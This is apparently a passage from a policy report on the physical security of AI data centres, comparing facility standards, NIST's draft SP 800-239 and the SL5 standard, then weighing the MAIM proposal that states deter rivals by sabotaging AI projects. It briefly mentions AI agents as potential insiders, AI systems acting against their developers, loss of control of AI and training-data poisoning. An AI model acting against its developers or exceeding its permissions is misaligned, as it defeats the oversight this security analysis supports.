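| EN 50600 (European) | The building, power, cooling, cabling and security, with classes for availability and for the protection of each area | Which classes the owner chose, and for what threats |
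| ISO/IEC 22237 (international) | Much the same, since it grew out of EN 50600 | The same |
| TIA-942 (American) | The site's location, structure, power, cooling and cabling, rated from 1 to 4 | Whether the spares would survive a deliberate attack |
| ISO 27001 (international) | Whether the company has a working system for managing information-security risks | Which sites it covers, and which risks the company decided to accept |
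| SOC 2 (American) | Whether the company's own controls meet set criteria, at one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2) | Whether the report covers availability, which is optional |

The first three are mainly about the facility and the other two are about how a company manages risk, so a customer may need one certificate of each kind. An operator could hold an ISO 27001 certificate for a building with weak walls, as long as it had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it. Another could have a TIA-942 rating of 4 but be slow to cancel a dismissed contractor's badge.

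None of the five defines a fixed attacker that every certified site must resist, as a design basis threat does. A high availability rating usually means that the site can keep running when equipment breaks down or is under maintenance. Amazon's losses in the Gulf show that this may offer little protection in a war.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses to train advanced models. The think tank concludes that these standards are still a sound basis but weren't designed for such a site. It finds, for example, that they don't do enough to control access to checkpoints or to ensure that nobody has altered them.

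An intruder who corrupts a training run's checkpoints before damaging the chips could turn a short delay into the loss of the whole run. The operator needs to keep some older copies that nobody can change, and to test that training can resume from them. The foundation also points out that stopping a cluster to investigate wastes expensive computing time. An operator should decide in advance who can order a stop, or staff may keep training on damaged data because nobody wants to be responsible for the cost.

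### What NIST's draft leaves out

The Washington think tank New America complained in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI data centres had received no security effort of their own. NIST's draft, SP 800-239, is a start on one. Guo and Tomlinson published it on 27 July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. It follows a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The final version would offer voluntary guidance to private companies.

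Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide the computing environment into separate zones for computation, storage, user access and management. In each zone, they look for threats that the older guidance does not cover well.

Several of these threats bear on sabotage. A customer who shares machines with others might run work designed to strain the power or cooling. Someone in the supply chain might tamper with equipment before it arrives. The draft also counts AI agents, programs that can act without a person approving each step, as potential insiders. An operator can't vet an agent with a background check, but it can limit the agent's permissions as it would a contractor's, and require a person to approve any command that could shut down a data hall.

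The draft's advice on recovery could also help after minor sabotage. When a machine fails partway through a training step, the surviving machines can redo just the missing part of that step instead of returning to the last checkpoint. This works only if enough of the cluster survives, as with the grouped training that Salpekar and colleagues tested.

Guo and Tomlinson leave five subjects to a "correlative initiative": the site perimeter, the building, the OT that runs power and cooling, the supply chain as a whole, and the staff. They mention that the OT work is under way but give the initiative no title or publication date. The clearest public sign of it is NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), which announced an online workshop planned for 22 and 23 July. The agenda included OT, facility construction, and physical and personnel security. It shows that NIST intends to deal with these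 subjects, but it contains no specifications that an operator could build to.

This division of labour is reasonable for NIST, because people who understand accelerators may know little about physical security. But it is awkward for operators, because a single attack can fall partly under each document, as when an intruder enters through a cooling controller and stops the chips. The draft also describes threats without estimating their likelihood or setting a design basis threat, so it can help an operator list assets and attackers but not decide how strong a wall should be. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data-centre security lacks established standards.

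### The attacker behind SL5

The SL5 standard is designed around the strongest attacker on a five-level scale. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described the scale in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level is meant to stop a stronger opponent than the one before. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state agencies, and Level 5 their highest-priority operations.

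Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe the Level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. The task force's main intended customer is a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. At that point, the task force argues, rival states would have strong reasons to steal the models or stop the company from developing them.

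The document is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This makes buildings urgent, because a company can't easily add continuous shielding to a hall full of working chips.

RAND's levels are a poor scale for physical sabotage, because they rank attackers mainly by their ability to break into well-defended computers. Iranian forces almost certainly needed neither $1 billion nor skills years ahead of public knowledge to damage Amazon's buildings. A site that met every Level 5 rule on networks could still burn down. Thiergart and colleagues list physical intrusion and insiders among the routes of attack, but not missiles or drones.

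### Rules for secret rooms

The task force borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) for its building requirements. The directive governs the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence. An SL5 site would have "Red Zones", which contain every machine with a network route to the protected information, and "Black Zones", which have no such route. Thiergart and colleagues require walls, floor and ceiling to form an unbroken barrier around a Red Zone, without windows unless safety rules demand them.

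Only people with the company's highest internal clearance could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers, would need a continuous escort. An operator that adopts this rule should agree an exception for fire crews beforehand. Otherwise, crews could be refused entry, as fire inspectors were at the server rooms in Daejeon.

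The choice of rules depends on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues explain that the relevant parts of ICD 705 differ according to whether a company wants only to prevent the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also to guard against sabotage, theft of research methods and AI systems acting against their developers. But their chapter on facilities sets out one group of requirements and does not mark which ones sabotage would add. Comparing the main rules with the two aims gives a rough answer:

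| Rule | Against theft | Against sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling | Prevent secret entry | Useful if they hold until guards arrive |
| Soundproofing | Prevents eavesdropping | No use |
| Radio shielding and filtered power lines | Stop equipment from leaking signals | Little use |
| Double-door entrances and two people present | Make it hard to act alone | Equally useful |
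| Alarms with a guard response in 5 or 15 minutes | May catch a thief before the thief leaves | Too slow for some attacks |

ICD 705 allows five minutes for a response where secret material is in the open and fifteen where it is locked in approved containers. A hall of running AI servers would presumably count as open. Five minutes may be enough to catch someone who has to find, copy and carry away a secret, but the arsonists at the Polish Starlink station were gone in three.

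Zoning has a similar limitation. A generator or chiller with no route to the model weights could stand in a Black Zone, outside the most heavily protected area. That is sensible if theft is the only danger, but guarding against sabotage also means protecting anything whose loss would stop the hall, even if it holds no information. The operator should therefore draw up a second map of the site, based on what the chips need to keep running.

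In the standard, Thiergart and colleagues often use "sabotage" to mean attempts to spoil AI research, for example by planting harmful examples in the training data. Their precautions against this, such as keeping outside data separate until someone has screened it, do not protect a data centre from fire. Readers should therefore check which kind of sabotage each rule covers.

### When protection from theft makes sabotage worse

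The most strictly controlled part of an SL5 site would be the "Weight Enclave", which contains the machines that can read the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Any data too large to send at that speed would have to travel on encrypted drives.

This is a strong defence against theft, but it makes off-site backups very slow. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, its weights take up 2 terabytes, and they are all a thief needs. To make stealing them take 30 days, the limit would have to be about

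2 × 10¹² × 8 / (30 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 million bits a second.

A full checkpoint of the same model takes up 14 terabytes. The operator needs all of it to resume training properly, so each backup over the same connection would take 210 days.

Couriers would be much faster. If one left each day and took six hours to reach the second site, the operator of the 9,600-chip training run in the earlier example would lose at most 30 hours' work in a fire, or

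9,600 × 30 = 288,000 GPU-hours.

That is 24 times the worst case with hourly copies and a fifteen-minute transfer, but only about 2 percent of the 13.8 million GPU-hours the run had used by day 60. An SL5 operator can therefore still keep the loss of work from a fire tolerable, provided that the second site is as secure as the first and staff send the drives.

Spreading the training itself over several sites would be much harder. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make this infeasible, and list it among their main open questions. The only example they give, which they call speculative, is a form of training in which the sites exchange results once a day by courier. Guo and Tomlinson note that training across several data centres makes a run more tolerant of faults, but that the long cables between sites give attackers more places to intercept or interrupt the traffic.

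A company has to decide whether theft or physical attack is the greater danger. If it thinks a rival state would rather copy its model than destroy its chips, one well-guarded enclave is the better choice. A company that expects drone attacks may prefer to use several sites, even though this raises the risk of theft. The greater danger could change during a crisis, when a state that had been stealing models might decide to attack instead.

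In the government's system, an official outside the project decides whether a secure room meets the rules. Under the draft SL5 standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would decide. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private vetting of staff, another substitute for government powers, can ever be good enough for Level 5. The same doubt applies to in-house inspection, because a security officer who fails a new building may delay the employer's most important project.

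### Whether data centres are critical infrastructure

Governments could require some of this by law, and whether they already do varies by country.

In the United States, a presidential memorandum of April 2024 recognises 16 critical-infrastructure sectors and gives each one a lead federal agency. Data centres are not one of these sectors. The American Security Project explains that AI sites fall under various existing sectors, so no single agency studies their risks or leads the response to an attack. It wants Congress to make them the seventeenth sector and set minimum standards for physical security. A new sector would give operators a clear place to report an attack, but it would protect buildings only if it came with the standards and funding.

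The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators closer contact with the security agencies and more government help in an emergency, but it didn't create new legal duties. In November 2025 the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would impose such duties on data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Nearly every large AI site would exceed both thresholds.

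The European Union regulates data centres mainly through NIS2, its cybersecurity directive. It requires companies that provide data-centre services to manage risks of every kind, including physical ones. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report within a month of that notification. If the authorities publish useful totals, these reports could eventually help assessors estimate how likely incidents are.

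However, NIS2's definition of a data-centre service is not meant to cover a company's in-house data centre. A business that rents space to an AI developer would therefore come under these rules, while a developer that trained models in its own building might not, even if the two buildings held the same chips and faced the same attackers. The developer would come under them if it also did something else that NIS2 covers, such as selling cloud services.

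## The proposal that states deter each other by threatening AI projects

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worried about a race between the United States, China and other powers to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They proposed that a state trying to dominate the world with superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable its project first. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that discouraged nuclear war. Under MAIM, the possibility of sabotage, which data centre owners want to prevent, would help to keep the peace.

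### What the three authors proposed

A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. If it lost control of the AI instead, its rivals would be in danger too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concluded that rivals would act before either happened. The responses they described escalate from espionage and covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They thought strikes on data centres would probably be unnecessary.

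Under MAIM a state acts before its rival has superintelligence, whereas under MAD it retaliates after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can check on one another more reliably.

The proposal is partly a forecast and partly advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected MAIM to become the default as nations realised what was at stake. They also want governments to make it more stable by explaining which projects they would sabotage, agreeing to inspections and building data centres away from cities.

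The argument needs four premises:

1. Rivals can see that the project exists and how far it has got.
2. They can disable it.
3. They will decide that stopping it is worth the risk of escalation.
4. The state running the project knows all this and holds back.

### Seeing the project

Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders can't easily tell what the chips inside are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a full count of chips and data centres would be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less money and equipment than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold adds that a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it, and that AI work is spread over many laboratories.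 Spying can itself raise tensions, because a state with enough access to monitor a project may also be able to steal the technology.

He warns that the United States might see China buying chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or that it might miss a powerful new model design.

Even good intelligence could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 assessments concern a project that threatens its rivals. If analysts recognise 80 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones, they will raise 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

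Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistakes do more harm if states have committed themselves to acting on what they see. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a credible threat to get the inspections. The state could threaten something other than the suspect project, but Abecassis expects states to resist that as blackmail.

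### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could disrupt today's AI projects fairly easily. Advanced training takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings that are hard to put underground because they are so big and hot. Most laboratories protect their information poorly. The pair also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Within weeks of the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which influenced much of the later debate. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates one of their objections, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement is about how much an attacker has to destroy. An attacker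 might be able to stop one training run by disabling a few sites, but would have to disable far more to stop a whole country's AI development.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the target state could also adapt by rebuilding its data centres, training elsewhere, spreading training over many sites or moving it underground. Salpekar and colleagues' work on grouped training suggests that spreading a run over several buildings is at least technically possible.

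Partial damage may cause only a short delay. MIRI's analysis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. If sabotage disabled 11 percent of the chips in a 100-day training run and the rest carried on, the run would take

100 / 0.89 ≈ 112 days.

To cause a year's delay, saboteurs would have to disable about 73 percent of the chips. Abecassis also expects developers to notice interference with training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. He accepts that this is a small sample, and players' choices in a game are weak evidence of what governments would do.

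A strike on a data centre also leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and any model weights stored elsewhere. Once a developer has a model that can do AI research, the developer can run copies of it on any suitable chips that remain, because inference is easier to move than training. Sabotage may therefore be less effective if a rival waits for clear proof of danger.

Theft could reduce the need for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, which would help it keep up. A commenter on their article who defends MAIM counts such theft as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

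### Choosing a threshold

Hendrycks and Khoja give an "intelligence recursion" as one example of a project that would justify sabotage. In such a project, AI systems would do all the research needed to build their successors, rather than only assist human researchers.

A developer can hand over research to AI in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. Abecassis also takes seriously the possibility that a recursion would last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years.

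They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This only weakly supports the argument, since rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

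Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will give one state complete dominance. If he is right, a threshold would be hard to define but also less important, because rivals would have time to catch up. The problem is worst if progress is fast enough to give one state a decisive lead but so smooth that no single step looks like an act of aggression.

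Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, by limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or the number anyone can gather in data centres. Rivals could monitor factories and large buildings more easily than research. The limits would delay some of AI's benefits, including many that pose no threat.

### The risk of nuclear war

The threat of American nuclear retaliation is another argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which said the country might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If that possibility deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also deter China from attacking an American data centre. Data centres are not an official critical-infrastructure sector in the United States, so Chinese leaders would have to guess whether the threat covered data centres.

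Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should escalate gradually. Early, limited sabotage would show how seriously a state took the danger and give its rival time to stop. They regard this as self-defence, because a bid for total dominance is itself coercive.

In the example above, 40 of 88 alarms were correct, or about 45 percent. If sabotage has an even chance of stopping a project, an attack has about a 23 percent chance of preventing domination. Leaders who thought domination as bad as nuclear war should attack only if that raised the chance of nuclear war by less than 23 percentage points. A covert cyberattack might easily meet that condition, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil might not. The mildest forms of sabotage are therefore the most believable threats but also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

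Rehman and colleagues feared that the two sides, anxiously watching each other, would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race itself. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Whether the threatened state would hold back

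Rehman and colleagues also argued that a believable threat might not deter a state. A state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to succeed.

A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let V be the value of winning the race and q the chance that rivals stop the project. Let C be any further cost of being attacked, such as a wider war, and S the value of developing AI more slowly in ways that rivals accept. Racing is the better choice if

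(1 − q)V − qC > S.

Suppose V is 100, q is 80 percent and C is zero, so racing is worth 20. If holding back means giving up everything, S is also zero, and the state races. But Hendrycks and Khoja want to discourage only the most dangerous methods, which would leave the state a slower path. If that path is worth 30, holding back is better. If q then falls to 60 percent, racing is worth 40 and is again the better choice.

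Rivals could restore the balance by raising C. With C at 50, racing would be worth only 10. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that it will fail. MIRI's analysis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, because sabotage alone is likely to cause only delays. States would then have to threaten things unconnected with AI, which would increase the risk of war.

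Oscar Delaney has put odds on a similar chain of premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review from December 2025, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American development by at least six months. He then gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

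0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance of a delay of at least six months. By his own definitions, though, the first two steps are enough for that, and their combined chance is 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that the United States would also give up the race. It seems to leave out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, where the threat works and nobody has to attack.

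### Why hardening weakens the deterrent

In the example, a fall in q from 80 to 60 percent was enough to restart the race. Hardening lowers q, so the best-protected data centres would undermine MAIM the most. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a narrow acceptable range for security, which has to be strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to see and sabotage one another's projects. On RAND's five-level scale, this would probably mean stopping at Level 3 or 4. Delaney lists avoiding Level 5 as one policy for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. A company that adopted the SL5 standard just to protect its weights from theft would still make its project harder for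 rivals to see and sabotage.

Many other defences hardly conflict with MAIM.

| Defence | Ordinary purpose | Effect on a rival state's threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fire walls, sprinklers and spare cooling | Limit damage from accidents and arson | Small |
| Vetting and two-person rules | Stop insiders | Moderate, because covert sabotage may need an insider |
| Off-site checkpoints | Save work after a fire | Moderate, because training can resume elsewhere |
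| Level 5 information security | Stops theft by states | Large, because rivals can't easily see or reach the project |
| Dispersed or underground sites | Limit damage from military strikes | Large, because rivals have to destroy more sites or stronger ones |

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends building data centres far from cities, which would reduce the number of civilians killed in a strike. Remote sites could also make ordinary attacks and accidents worse, because police and fire crews would take longer to arrive.

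Companies own most of these sites and have good reasons to protect them, including the cost of insurance. A government that wanted MAIM would have to persuade or force companies to leave expensive buildings vulnerable for the sake of international stability.

Construction is also a dangerous period, because a state that expects that it won't be able to stop a project once the chips are underground has a reason to attack before the bunker is finished. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could threaten any project that tries to build a large underground data centre.

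Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that keeps hardening its project despite warnings and limited sabotage would confirm its hostile intentions. Since the strikes of 2026, a bunker alone is weaker evidence of such intentions. The UAE and Russia both took an interest in underground sites after drone attacks, and either could want that protection without planning to pursue superintelligence.

Some RAND researchers recommend hardening AI infrastructure for the sake of stability. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure, so that a first strike would achieve little. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first an accepted policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing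 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI infrastructure that can survive an attack, and for defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however fast AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

The two sides disagree about whether to fortify data centres because they expect different dangers. If superintelligence could suddenly make one state dominant, fortifying data centres would remove one of the few ways to prevent that. If power will shift gradually, as Mazarr expects, leaving them exposed invites attacks and achieves little.

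MAIM also has to be compared with the alternatives. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage and in a US government race for dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium with mutual sabotage and high in the race. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, which they rate low on both risks but difficult to achieve. They based these ratings on their own judgement, without a formula.

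### A model of rivals weakening each other

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) studies the same rivalry without taking superintelligence as its starting point. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation controls its own AI technology. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects that links chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers to a nation's total computing power. Each nation can increase its own supply of these or try to reduce its rival's. The methods range from drone strikes and cyberattacks to economic pressure and propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres.

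In the model, a shortage of one resource can limit the use of all the others. Suppose a nation has enough chips for 10 gigawatts of AI computing but only 6 gigawatts of electricity to run them. Losing 3 gigawatts' worth of chips would not reduce its output at first, because it couldn't power all its chips anyway. Losing 3 gigawatts of electricity would halve its output. A government that protects only its most expensive equipment could therefore leave the resource that limits its output unprotected.

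The model also includes an arms race. A rival's growing strength can lead a nation to build faster as well as to consider sabotage. MAIM is meant to slow the race through the danger of sabotage, but fear of the rival could speed it up. Clancy and Naugle's diagram can't show which effect would be stronger, because it has no numerical relationships and they leave for later work the question of which measures each nation would choose. They also assume that national power in AI depends on total computing capacity, so data centres predictably come out as important targets.

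### The evidence from 2026

Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres as proof that data centres have already become strategic targets. They say Iran did not carry out its later threats against American companies, but this claim overlooks the strike reported on an Amazon site in Bahrain in April.

The strikes in the Gulf and Russia are good evidence that drones can put data centres out of service, but weaker evidence that an attacker could stop a leading AI project. Nobody has shown that Amazon's sites were training a large model, and Yandex says that its supercomputers survived.

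They are also a poor guide to whether the United States or China would risk attacking the other. Iran and Ukraine were already at war, so hitting a data centre added relatively little to the dangers they faced. For China, attacking an American site in peacetime would be a much bigger step. Ukraine struck data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, without provoking a nuclear response, but it had already been bombing Russian refineries and power stations.

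Neither attacker said it was trying to prevent superintelligence, and the reasons they gave came from the wars they were already fighting.

Russia and Ukraine could each reach the other's data centres, and both attacked anyway. This shows that mutual vulnerability doesn't always prevent attacks, at least in a war that has already removed most reasons for restraint. A fairer test of MAIM would be a peacetime case in which one leading AI power slowed a project because another had threatened it. Outsiders might not recognise such a case because, as Delaney notes, a government that gave in could attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns.
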